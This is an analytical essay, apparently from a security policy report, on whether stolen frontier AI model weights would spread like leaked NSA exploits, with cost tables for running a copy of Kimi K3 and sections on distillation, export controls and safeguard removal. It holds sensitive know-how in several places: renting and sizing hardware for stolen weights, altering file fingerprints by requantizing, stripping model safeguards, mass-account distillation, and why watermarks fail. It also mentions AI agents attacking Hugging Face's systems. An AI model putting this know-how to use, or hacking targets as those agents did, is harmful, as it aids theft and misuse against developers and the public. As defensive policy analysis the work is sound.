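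Exploits help defenders too. Testers use Metasploit to check whether their own networks are vulnerable, and thousands of people learned from Elad Erez's free scanner that their machines still needed Microsoft's patch. After a public leak, anyone can examine the exploit.

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published it, but a thief who doesn't share a stolen model gives defenders no copy to study or use. They would have to rely on the developer for access to the same model, with safeguards that might block them during an attack.

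## Does the need for hardware keep stolen weights out of use?

A thief who keeps a stolen model to himself still needs hardware to run it on. A leaked exploit runs on an ordinary laptop, so this need hardly matters. A worm like WannaCry requires even less hardware from its makers, because it spreads from its victims' computers.

A large model works only while its weights are in the memory of accelerators, which are specialised AI chips. An agent that attacks ten companies uses roughly ten times as much chip time as one that attacks a single company. The thief can't move this work onto his victims' office computers, because chips that share a model have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections that office computers lack.

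Ord and Banerjee think the cost of hardware removes much of a thief's gain, while RAND's figures make that cost look small. They all wrote before anyone could download a near-frontier model and measure what it takes to run.

### How many chips one copy needs

Developers of the leading closed models don't disclose how many weights the models have, so outsiders can't calculate how much hardware a stolen copy would need. The best stand-in is Kimi K3. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and concedes that it still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

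For a model with P weights stored at b bits each, on chips with M bytes of memory, the smallest number of chips that can hold it is

P × b / (8 × M), rounded up

K3 takes up 2.8 TB at 8 bits per weight and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Nvidia's H200, a widely rented accelerator, has 141 GB of memory, so K3 needs at least 20 H200s at 8 bits or 10 at 4 bits.

Moonshot publishes the weights at 4 bits, but the file is 1.56 TB, which is larger than 4 bits per weight would require. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, Moonshot left some parts of the model, including the attention layers, out of the 4-bit compression. The format also stores a scaling number for each group of 32 weights. The larger file raises the minimum to 12 H200s, but cloud companies mostly rent these chips in servers of eight, so the practical number is 16.

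The spare chips are useful because a model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. A user who ran K3 on two such servers reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that the weights filled about 103 GB of each chip's memory, and the settings left room for about 309,000 tokens of text in progress. That would fit three agents with 100,000 tokens of files and notes each, or 54 conversations of under 6,000 tokens each.

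Newer chips have more memory, so a model can run on fewer of them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the project behind vLLM, a free program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300s. It takes 16 of the older B200s, because eight hold only 1.44 TB.

A closed model could be much larger than K3. One with 10 trillion weights would need at least 36 H200s (five servers) at 4 bits per weight, or 71 (nine servers) at 8 bits. Either would still be a modest order for a cloud company.

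### What one copy costs to rent

A thief can rent this hardware instead of buying it. The cloud company CoreWeave lists a server with eight H200s at $65.12 an hour and one with eight B300s at $150.40. Amazon's cloud division lists lower rates in *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* for customers who reserve and pay in advance. Runpod rents out B300s at $10.49 each per hour and bills by the second. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists a cluster of 16 B200s at $9.86 per chip per hour, with a two-week minimum.

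The table shows the cost of running one copy of K3 at these prices, counting a month as 730 hours. CoreWeave's prices are from early December 2026 and AWS's are from August.

| Hardware | Provider and terms | Per hour | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H200s | CoreWeave, on demand | $130 | $95,000 |
| 16 H200s | AWS, reserved | $96 | $70,000 |
| 16 H200s | CoreWeave, spot | $47 | $35,000 |
| 8 B300s | CoreWeave, on demand | $150 | $110,000 |
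| 8 B300s | AWS, reserved | $112 | $82,000 |
| 8 B300s | Runpod, on demand | $84 | $61,000 |
| 8 B300s | CoreWeave, spot | $43 | $32,000 |
| 16 B200s | Lambda, two weeks or more | $158 | $115,000 |

Spot machines are cheap because the provider can take them back when it needs them. A thief could tolerate these interruptions. K3 took 13 minutes to start on the H200 servers, so the thief would lose little beyond the unfinished work each time.

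The cost of hardware to run stolen weights is small for a state. RAND put the upkeep of a cyber weapon at roughly $5 million to $15 million a year, while running a copy of K3 on Lambda's B200s would cost about $1.4 million. The cost matters more for criminals. WannaCry's makers collected only about $140,000 in ransom, enough to rent 16 H200s from AWS for two months.

But a criminal doesn't need to rent for months. Eight B300s from Runpod would cost about $4,000 for 48 hours, if Runpod had eight free in one machine. Someone who had already chosen his targets could do a lot in that time.

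Criminals also steal computing. In the LLMjacking cases that Google's investigators described, the charges reached $1 million at some organisations, enough to rent 16 of Lambda's B200s for more than eight months. Those thieves were stealing access to models, but an intruder with a company's cloud login might also be able to rent accelerators on its account until someone noticed the charges.

### Why a single copy is inefficient

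Accelerators cost the same per hour whether they serve one request or many. On the 16 H200s, K3 generated 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and about 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests. At AWS's reserved price, a million tokens would cost about $1,580 with one request and $180 with 54, while Moonshot charges its customers $15.

The gap is smaller on newer chips. Lambda ran K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. The system generated 298 tokens a second in total, so an hour's rent of $158 covered about 4.3 million tokens of input and 1.1 million of output. Moonshot would charge about $29 for the same work, or less if the model had already processed some of the input.

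Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked accelerators, because large installations are more efficient. Moonshot can also keep its accelerators busy with customers around the clock. This supports Banerjee's doubt that a thief could compete with a developer on price.

A thief who uses the model himself doesn't have to compete with anyone, so he might be willing to pay five or even a hundred times the market price for answers that the developer would refuse to sell him.

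### From one copy to a fleet

Lambda's test suggests that one copy can serve 32 agents at roughly 9 tokens a second each. Each agent would then cost about $3,600 a month, less than an American company pays a junior security tester. If an intrusion took a million tokens of output, an agent would finish one in about 30 hours, for about $150 per target.

A ransomware group attacking a few dozen companies could easily afford $150 for each. Attacking 200,000 targets, as WannaCry did in two days, would cost about $29 million and take one copy of the model more than 20 years, so an attacker who wanted to move quickly would need many copies.

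Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at a time on its internal platform. The next table estimates what it would take to run that many agents, or fewer, on K3. The estimates assume 32 agents per copy and Lambda's prices, which fall to $8.87 per chip for clusters of 256 or more.

| Agents at once | Copies of K3 | B200s | Rent per month | Who could plausibly pay |
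|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32 | 1 | 16 | $115,000 | A successful criminal group; a lone hacker for a few days |
| 1,000 | 32 | 512 | $3.3 million | A state service; perhaps the richest criminal groups |
| 30,000 | 938 | 15,008 | $97 million | A large AI company, or a state with a national AI programme |

The estimate could be off by several times in either direction. Agents often wait for a command to finish, which frees the chips for other agents, and a large installation would serve more agents per chip. But agents doing long tasks need much more working memory than Lambda's short requests did. Anthropic's models may also be larger or smaller than K3.

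The gap between the first row and the last matters most to a state that wants to use a stolen model for research. The model Banerjee imagines could speed up AI research fivefold only if thousands of agents could work at once and had additional accelerators for their experiments. A country with a few thousand accelerators would get only part of that benefit. Ord's argument about the cost of inference is strongest for this use.

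Someone who wants to do harm may never need the hardware in the last row. Even the first row overstates what he needs, because he can use a model's output without running the model. An exploit written by a stolen model runs on an ordinary laptop, and a worm built around it would spread for free. Nobody who copied GLM-5.3's exploits for Firefox, for example, would need an accelerator. Following written instructions for growing a virus wouldn't take one either, although it would take a laboratory. Hardware limits how many agents a thief can run, but it hardly limits how far their output can spread.

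### Cheaper ways to run a stolen model

The simplest way to reduce the hardware needed is to store the weights with fewer bits, but Moonshot has already done most of this for K3. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud vendor, points out that Moonshot trained the model to work at 4 bits and that compressing it further usually lowers quality. At 2 bits, K3 would take up about 700 GB and fit on a single server of eight H200s, which would halve the rent. A thief might be able to compress a closed model more than K3 if its developer stores it at 8 or 16 bits.

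A thief could also run the model without accelerators. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, made up largely of many specialised parts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time. Because the active weights change from token to token, all 2.8 trillion must be available, but a large server could hold them in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than accelerator memory.

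Stored at 4 bits each, 104 billion weights take up 52 GB. A good server processor can read roughly 500 GB a second from ordinary memory, so if it reads all these weights for each token, it could produce at most about ten tokens a second, and in practice fewer. It would also be very slow at reading long documents, which agents do all the time. But a patient person with a few questions could tolerate these speeds, and the misuse that worries Nevo and Amodei is closer to that kind of use than mass hacking is.

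A third route is to run the large model for a while and train a small one on its answers. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per weight and fits on one good gaming graphics card. Nous Research used about 52.8 million tokens to change the political views of a model that size. A copy of K3 on Lambda's B200s could generate that many tokens in about two days for less than $8,000.

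But teaching a model new skills is harder, as OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss's hacking showed. A small model trained on a stolen one would probably learn its style and many of its facts, but lack much of the persistence that lets the best models finish long attacks. Most of the risk from a small copy would then come from its knowledge, and the thief would still need the large model for the difficult work.

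Better software can also make a model run faster on the same chips. The vLLM developers describe a small companion model that guesses several tokens ahead, so that K3 can check all of them in one step. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second without changing K3's weights. The companion model is free, but it works only with K3, so someone who stole a closed model would have to train a new companion for it.

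### Rents, reasoning and the work of setting up

The price of renting a given chip has been rising lately. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that AWS raised the hourly rate for a server with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 in most regions. By August 2026 the same type of server cost $47.76 an hour, 38% more than before the first increase, even though the H200 was no longer Nvidia's newest chip.

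Chips are also hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. A thief with no record as a good customer might have to wait behind companies that reserved capacity weeks earlier.

The price of a token from a near-frontier model hasn't obviously fallen either. In 2024 RAND estimated a cost of half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, and two years later Moonshot charged $15 per million for K3's output. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because RAND's is a cost and Moonshot's is a price. Any fixed level of ability has become cheaper, though, as the small models in AISLE's experiment suggest.

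A stolen model gets cheaper to run as chips and software improve, unless rents rise faster. But the next model a thief wants to steal may be larger and may write more text before it answers. K3 cannot reply without reasoning first. At the speed each request got in Lambda's test, 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take three hours.

Setting up the model also takes skill. Moonshot helped the vLLM developers support K3 before its release, but the user with the H200s found that vLLM loaded far too much data onto each chip and had to switch to SGLang, another free program. SGLang had a ready-made recipe for H200s, but it still needed two fixes before the servers would work together. Nobody would have published a recipe for a stolen closed model, and the thief might have to work out the architecture and then write much of the software himself.

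The model might help him with that. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on optimising the code that runs on the chips. But a thief would first need another model, or his own staff, to get the stolen one running. A state laboratory or a good engineer at an AI company could do this, but the man in Addis Ababa, who used models that other people were running, probably could not.

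### Export controls and checks on customers

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls do more to stop someone from running many copies of a model than from running one. Someone who wants 15,000 chips has to find a large supplier, a building and a power connection, each of which is hard to hide, while 16 chips fit in two servers.

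Smugglers move far more than that. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said that one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. If each chip cost $40,000, that would be about 4,000 chips, enough to run 250 copies of K3.

Even under the controls, the Chinese company Moonshot trained K3 and sells access to it. Its launch page describes tests on H200s and on another vendor's chips, but Moonshot doesn't disclose where those H200s were or how it got access to them. A Chinese state agency with stolen weights could presumably find enough hardware to run a few hundred agents, but running tens of thousands would mean taking chips away from companies like Moonshot.

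Controls on exporting chips don't automatically stop anyone from renting them abroad. AWS offers servers with eight H200s in Jakarta, Mumbai and São Paulo at the same price as in Ohio. But a thief who rents has to deal with a company that can ask who he is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large models. The reporting requirement would probably have missed a thief, because he would be running a finished model rather than training one. The identity check might have caught a careless thief, though a thief could get around it by using a front company or somebody else's account.

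Even a careful provider would struggle to recognise a stolen model. Since July, any business might have a legitimate reason to load 1.5 TB of weights onto 16 accelerators, and providers don't normally inspect what their customers run. If the developer knew of the theft, it could give providers a digital fingerprint of the file to look for, but a thief could change the fingerprint by converting the weights to a different number of bits.

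Once a provider identifies the thief, it can switch off the machines he is using. Nobody could do that to all the laptops running EternalBlue. But the thief would still have his copy of the weights, and could start again with another provider as soon as he had a new account and 16 available chips.

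## Would stolen weights spread to weaker attackers?

A successful criminal group could rent sixteen accelerators, at least for a few days at a time. But it would first need the weights, and whoever stole them might not want to share them.

A secret tool usually reaches ordinary criminals in four steps. Somebody steals it, the thief or a later holder publishes or sells it, somebody skilled adapts it for less skilled people, and those people find equipment that can run it. EternalBlue got through these steps unusually easily because the Shadow Brokers published it for free, with a program for launching it, and it ran on a laptop. Other exploits built for states have spread more slowly, and some are not known to have reached criminals.

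### Copying an exploit from an attack

A victim who records an attack may be able to reuse the exploit against someone else, as the espionage group Buckeye probably did with the NSA's tools.

Symantec's *Buckeye* traces the Buckeye group's first known use of NSA tools to 31 March 2016, in an attack on a target in Hong Kong. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. It had written its own program, Bemstour, to install a version of the NSA's DoublePulsar implant. Bemstour exploited a flaw that the NSA's EternalRomance also used, and it needed a second flaw, a zero-day of Buckeye's own, to learn how the victim's memory was laid out. The group never used the NSA's launching program, which suggests that it had only a few of the tools.

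Symantec's press release *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers* describes the first case the company said it had seen of a group recovering unknown exploits from attacks on itself and using them on others, a possibility people had long discussed in theory.

Buckeye's known activity stopped in mid-2017, but somebody kept using its tools, with different malware, until at least September 2018. Somebody was still developing Bemstour in March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the zero-day. Symantec doesn't know whether Buckeye passed the tools on or kept using them covertly. The attacks all looked like attempts to steal information, so there is no sign that the tools had reached ordinary criminals.

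The security company Check Point found a second case, with better evidence of copying. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) examined an exploit they named Jian, which Microsoft had attributed to APT31, a Chinese espionage group. It lets an intruder who is already on a Windows computer take full control of the machine. They concluded that APT31 had copied Jian from EpMe, an exploit that the NSA's hacking unit is believed to have built by 2013.

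Two groups can find the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen looked for similarities unrelated to the flaw. Jian and EpMe arranged their data in memory the same way and contained the same arbitrary values, including a two-character string that made no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Jian also had code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA's developers had a reason to include this code, because EpMe shared a module with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000.

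Copying an exploit evidently takes less understanding than writing one, since APT31 doesn't seem to have fully understood the one it copied. A debugging message in its copy, Jian, wrongly describes the flaw as an overflow, and the developers changed one numbering scheme only halfway, as if they were afraid of breaking something.

Jian contained instructions for both 32-bit and 64-bit Windows, so Itkin and Cohen think APT31 had the original files and not just a recording of network traffic. APT31 might have captured the files when the NSA attacked a Chinese target, found them on a third party's network that both were spying on, or broken into the NSA's own infrastructure. It had copied the exploit by October 2014 and used it until Lockheed Martin discovered it and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017.

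APT31 kept its copy for about 29 months and lost the use of it the same way the NSA did, because a target noticed. Both Chinese groups were skilled, and neither published what it had.

### Selling exploits on

Exploits also spread when somebody sells them. Peter Williams, an Australian, was a general manager at an American defense contractor that built hacking tools for the US government and its allies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, or at most about $500,000 each. His employer lost $35 million. A judge sentenced him in February 2026.

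*Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) names the broker as Operation Zero, which says it resells exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Williams worked for ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency, before joining a company that became part of the exploit developer L3Harris Trenchant.

The prosecutor said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, but the Department of Justice doesn't say who bought them from the broker or whether anybody used them. Williams's contracts gave him regular payments for support after the sale, so the broker expected to need help. A buyer of stolen weights would probably need more, since nobody publishes instructions for running a closed model. An employee who could explain the software might be worth nearly as much to the buyer as the weights.

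Coruna is the best recent example of a sophisticated hacking tool reaching ordinary criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that users could combine into five complete attacks. It worked on iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. In February 2025 Google caught a customer of a surveillance software company using parts of it. That summer, suspected Russian spies hid it in Ukrainian websites they had hacked and delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency websites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones regardless of location.

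The criminals' adapted version of the kit searched the victim's notes for phrases such as "bank account" and had modules for stealing from more than a dozen cryptocurrency apps. Google thinks a language model may have written some of the comments in their code. One of the criminals mistakenly used the debug version, which left the exploits and their internal names unprotected, and Google collected the whole kit.

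Google doesn't know how Coruna passed between these groups, but suspects a market in "second hand" exploits. That would make sense, because most of the kit was old. Apple had fixed one of the main flaws it exploited in January 2024, 13 months before Google first saw the kit and nearly two years before the criminals' campaign. By then the kit was no use against careful targets who kept their phones updated, but it still worked on people who hadn't updated. Two weeks after the Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several groups had adopted DarkSword, a second set of iPhone exploits.

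A leaked exploit can also remain partly useful to attackers after the flaws it uses are patched. Google warns that the groups with Coruna now have advanced techniques that they can combine with newly found flaws. The benefit is limited, since somebody still has to find those flaws.

Stolen weights would be harder to resell than old exploits. An old exploit still works on old phones, and there may be no free substitute for it. Free models, on recent evidence, match a frontier model within four to ten months. A state that had finished with a stolen model might be willing to sell it, but by then criminals would have little reason to buy it.

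### Who could steal the weights

Nevo and colleagues at RAND grade AI developers on five levels, based on the most capable attacker each developer could probably keep out. Each level corresponds to an operation of a certain size.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Operation RAND has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
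| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that, according to two unnamed people, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has looked into both companies' security, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said that the labs could do a lot more and that the government should require it.

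Anthropic had already admitted part of this in August, when it wrote in a risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it protects its models with several layers of security and uses AI in them, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

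Reaching a higher security level would slow the companies down. Rosen said they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. Researchers who need the weights would face these restrictions every day, while a theft might never happen.

If the rating is right, a serious state agency would have a good chance of stealing weights. Banerjee guessed that some states might pay $100 million or more for them, ten times the budget of the operations that level 4 should stop, so those states would have reason to mount larger ones. Most criminals would have a harder time, although a rating of "just below level 3" doesn't rule out theft by a well-organised gang. Compression also makes a large file easier to take out.

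Insiders are harder to classify. RAND counts them among the attackers that level 3 should stop, but Anthropic has stated that a sophisticated insider might succeed. People with legitimate access leaked both LLaMA and Miqu. Williams had a senior job at a company whose whole business was secret exploits, and he kept stealing for three years. An insider at an AI company could sell the weights to a state, as Williams in effect did with exploits, or publish them out of conviction or carelessness. Publication would help weaker attackers more than a sale would.

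### Why a state might keep the weights to itself

Nobody has documented a state hoarding stolen weights, so the argument that a state would hoard them rests on states' incentives and on what they have done with stolen exploits.

A state that published stolen weights would reveal the theft, as Banerjee noted. The developer would then look for the way in and close it, and the state would lose its chance to steal the next model. Publishing would also give the model to every rival state, and to criminals at home who might use it against the state's banks and ministries.

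A state could hide its use of a stolen model more easily than its use of a stolen exploit. The target of a hacking agent can record the commands the agent sends and the code it runs, but not the weights, which stay on the attacker's machines. Hugging Face, for instance, couldn't tell from its records which model the agent that broke in was using.

Axelrod and Iliev's formula shows how much this matters, although they wrote about exploits and not models. An exploit is less likely to survive a year in which its owner uses it (Stealth) than one in which he doesn't (Persistence), so he does well to wait for something worth the risk. For a model that stays on its holder's own machines, the two chances are nearly equal, and the formula reduces to

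V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / (1 − wP)

The gap in value between the model and the exploit is largest when the holder uses the resource every year, however low the stakes. With the same die, and with w of 0.9 and P of 0.8 as before, the model is worth 3.5 / 0.28, or 12.5, compared with 5.77 for the exploit. The model's holder has no reason to save it for one large attack, so he can use it constantly without telling anyone.

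The assumption that Stealth equals Persistence is slightly too strong. An agent might do something reckless that points to a particular developer's model, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The thief could also fail to keep the weights secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation holding the weights has an independent 5% chance each year of losing them to somebody who publishes them. If the thief shares the weights with another agency, a contractor and a cloud company, there are four holders, and the yearly risk rises from 5% to about 19%.

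The Shadow Brokers are a counterexample because they published exploits. Nobody knows whether they were working for a state. They held the Eternal exploits for more than three months before publishing them. In Itkin and Cohen's timeline, a list of files the group released on 8 January 2017 showed that it already had them. A thief might likewise publish stolen weights to embarrass the United States, or to ruin a company whose value depends on keeping them secret.

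States have kept other stolen tools secret for a long time. APT31, for example, kept Jian secret for 29 months. If a state hid a stolen model for that long, recent evidence suggests that free models would overtake it well before anyone found out. Weaker attackers would then get nothing from the theft itself.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't reveal the weights, and much of it is legitimate. Toner (2026) pointed out to a Senate committee in April that the big AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models. Academics also distil companies' models in their research.

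Some companies distill models on a large scale against the developer's wishes. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest but had some of the most specific requests. Its accounts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind an answer it had already given, which produced examples for teaching another model to reason. They also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide so that another model could learn from the grades. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and on agents that use tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax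 moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Closing an account stops an intruder who has only one, but works much less well against someone with thousands.

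Anthropic says it has high confidence in these accusations and that details of some requests matched particular researchers at DeepSeek and the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It hasn't published the underlying records. It also competes with the three companies and used the campaigns to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

The American government has since made similar accusations. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation. According to MeriTalk, the agencies accused the same three companies, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that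 the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. The agencies may have drawn on evidence from the same American companies, so the advisory may not be a fully independent check.

Distilling a model gives an attacker less than stealing its weights. A distiller learns only from the questions he asks, and he needs his own base model, chips and engineers to make use of the answers. The developer can also see his requests, and Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A thief with the weights could ask as many questions as his hardware allowed, unobserved. He could also see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, which is more useful for training than the finished text and which companies mostly hide.

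But distillation does more to help weaker attackers, because Moonshot, Z.ai and others on the agencies' list publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone who can download a file may therefore get some of a closed model's abilities, even though the closed model's own weights never leaked. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their models' hacking ability came from distillation.

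A state with stolen weights could take the same route by letting a national AI company train on the stolen model's answers and publish the resulting model under the company's name. Nobody has reported a state doing this, but most of the reasons for hoarding would not apply. The stolen weights would stay secret and the theft would look like ordinary progress or distillation, while the ability still spread.

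### If somebody published the file

If an activist or a careless employee put a frontier model's weights online, people would first have to check whether the file was real. Hobbyists could test Miqu at home, but few people could run a model that needs 16 accelerators. Somebody could upload a different model under a famous name, and the developer might refuse to comment. The developer could use a secret phrase of the kind Banerjee suggests to tell whether the file was genuine, but nobody else could.

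A company with spare chips could probably settle the matter within days, and work on adapting the model would start. This takes hardly any time for small models. Gemma 4's safeguards were removed within 90 minutes. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from a very large model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Few criminals could then run the model themselves, but one group could rent the hardware and sell access to others, who would need only a laptop and a way to pay. Thieves already resell access to companies' AI accounts in much the same way.

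Reputable cloud companies would refuse to offer a stolen model, which would remove the cheapest way to serve it to many people. A criminal service would be more expensive, and the police could try to shut it down. It would also compete with free models that any business can legally host. Its best customers would be people who wanted abilities that free models would take months to match, such as building difficult exploits.

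That period may be short. The committee reported that in September 2026 an American AI developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch AI estimated in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking as a whole, so the model may be closer to the best at building exploits than at other hacking skills. The ability to build complete exploits went from about 40 chosen companies to the public in less time than APT31 spent using Jian.

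Attackers are already using free models against real targets. The committee cites public reports that somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days of each other in late September and early October, using a free Chinese security-testing tool and a DeepSeek model to run it. EternalBlue reached criminals because somebody stole and released it, but this attacker could use a model that its developer had chosen to release.

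Developers could stop releasing free models. The committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If developers did stop, a leaked frontier model would keep its lead over free ones for longer, and a state or broker with an old copy would find more buyers.

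## Which lessons from leaked hacking tools hold for weights, and which mislead

Security officials and companies drew several lessons from the 2017 leak, and people now apply them to AI models. Each lesson depends on some feature of exploits, so it applies to weights only if they share that feature. Nobody seems to have checked the lessons against weights one by one, so the conclusions here are inferences.

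### Secrets that many people hold will leak

The NSA lost its hacking tools despite guarding them, and this lesson holds for weights. An exploit is hard to keep secret because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and because the people who use it need access to it. Weights share both features, and people with legitimate access caused the two well-known leaks of weights.

Weights are easier to guard in one respect, though. An exploit's owner has to send it out to use it, while a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and send out only answers. The weights are also slow to copy because the file is so large. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take about three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights at 10 megabits per second, copying would take more than 14 days. Customers would hardly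 notice the cap, because an instance of K3 that generates 300 tokens per second sends out only about 10 kilobits of text per second.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic. Such a limit would not have helped the NSA, because its EternalBlue exploit is small enough to send as an email attachment. It also wouldn't stop an insider who could carry a drive out of the building, or a patient thief who compressed the weights first.

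### Easy packaging matters more than the secret itself

Skilled people could find the flaw from Microsoft's patch of 14 March 2017, but the known mass attacks came only after the Shadow Brokers published a working kit a month later. Once a skilled person has put the hard part of an exploit into a program, others only have to run it.

This is true of small models. Free software let people run LLaMA on laptops within a week of its leak, and free tools now strip out refusals. But nobody can shrink a model with trillions of weights to fit on a laptop without losing much of the capability that made it worth stealing. A criminal could rent chips and sell access, but the police could then find his servers.

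Packaging also can't give a model abilities it lacks, as OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss's hacking showed. The lesson therefore partly holds. Packaging affects how many people can use stolen weights, but the weights themselves matter more than a secret flaw did. A capable model even does some of the packaging, as it did for the man in Addis Ababa.

### Warn the vendor so that a patch exists first

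The Washington Post reported that the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. The Shadow Brokers had offered Windows tools for sale in January 2017, with a list of file names. Microsoft canceled its February monthly patches at short notice and released MS17-010 in March. Microsoft has never publicly said who reported the flaws, so the connection between these events rests on the newspaper's sources.

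The warning probably prevented much damage, since the patch came out 31 days before the exploit leaked. But the NSA had kept the flaw secret for years. Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for stockpiling flaws and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles.

A warning helps when somebody can fix the problem for everyone, as Microsoft could. No vendor can do that for a stolen model, but the model's developer can still warn the vendors whose products it can attack. Project Glasswing was in effect such a warning, given before any known theft.

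The other useful warning would go to the developer. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, urges American intelligence agencies to look for foreign plans to steal models and tell the companies quickly, partly through classified briefings. It also calls for officials to learn what companies' unreleased models can do, because otherwise Chinese hackers might know more about them than American national security leaders do. This lesson holds in part, provided the warnings come before the theft.

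### The danger fades once patches spread

EternalBlue depended on one flaw, so every patched machine reduced its value. Weights don't depend on any particular flaw, and nobody can recall them after release, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

A simple calculation shows the difference for hacking. Suppose the holder of a stolen model finds r usable flaws a month, defenders learn of each one d months later, and the number of unpatched machines then halves every h months. If we count a flaw as half a flaw once half the machines have the patch, the thief's stock of usable flaws settles at

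r × (d + h / 0.69)

At ten flaws a month, with Verizon's patching speed for large organisations (h of about 1.6 months), the stock would settle at about 23 even if defenders learned of every flaw immediately. If they learned of each flaw three months late, it would settle at about 53. An exploit kit that nobody adds to would eventually work only on the few machines that never get a patch.

The thief will eventually run short of flaws to exploit if defenders search the same code with better models. Until then, patching limits the damage without ending it. Software updates also can't stop someone from using a model to help make a biological virus. The lesson from leaked exploits is therefore dangerously misleading, because officials who expect a crisis of a few months may stop paying attention too soon.

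### Look for the tool's known traces

After the 2017 leak, defenders could recognise the NSA's tools. A machine infected with DoublePulsar answered a certain network request with 81 in a field where a clean machine returns 65. Within days the security firm Countercept published a script that sent this request, and researchers scanning the internet found tens of thousands of infected machines.

This worked because every copy of the implant behaved the same way and sat on the victim's computer. Stolen weights stay on the thief's machines, and an agent can write new commands for each target, so a victim may not be able to tell which model was used in the attack, as Hugging Face found. Defenders can look for signs of automation, such as commands arriving faster than a person could type, but a free model would produce much the same signs.

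Developers can make a model's answers recognisable by slightly favouring some words over others, in a pattern that software can detect. They usually add the pattern in the program that chooses each word, so thieves running the weights with their own software would leave it out. In 2023 Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford trained models to produce such a pattern without that program's help, but found that further training on ordinary text removed it.

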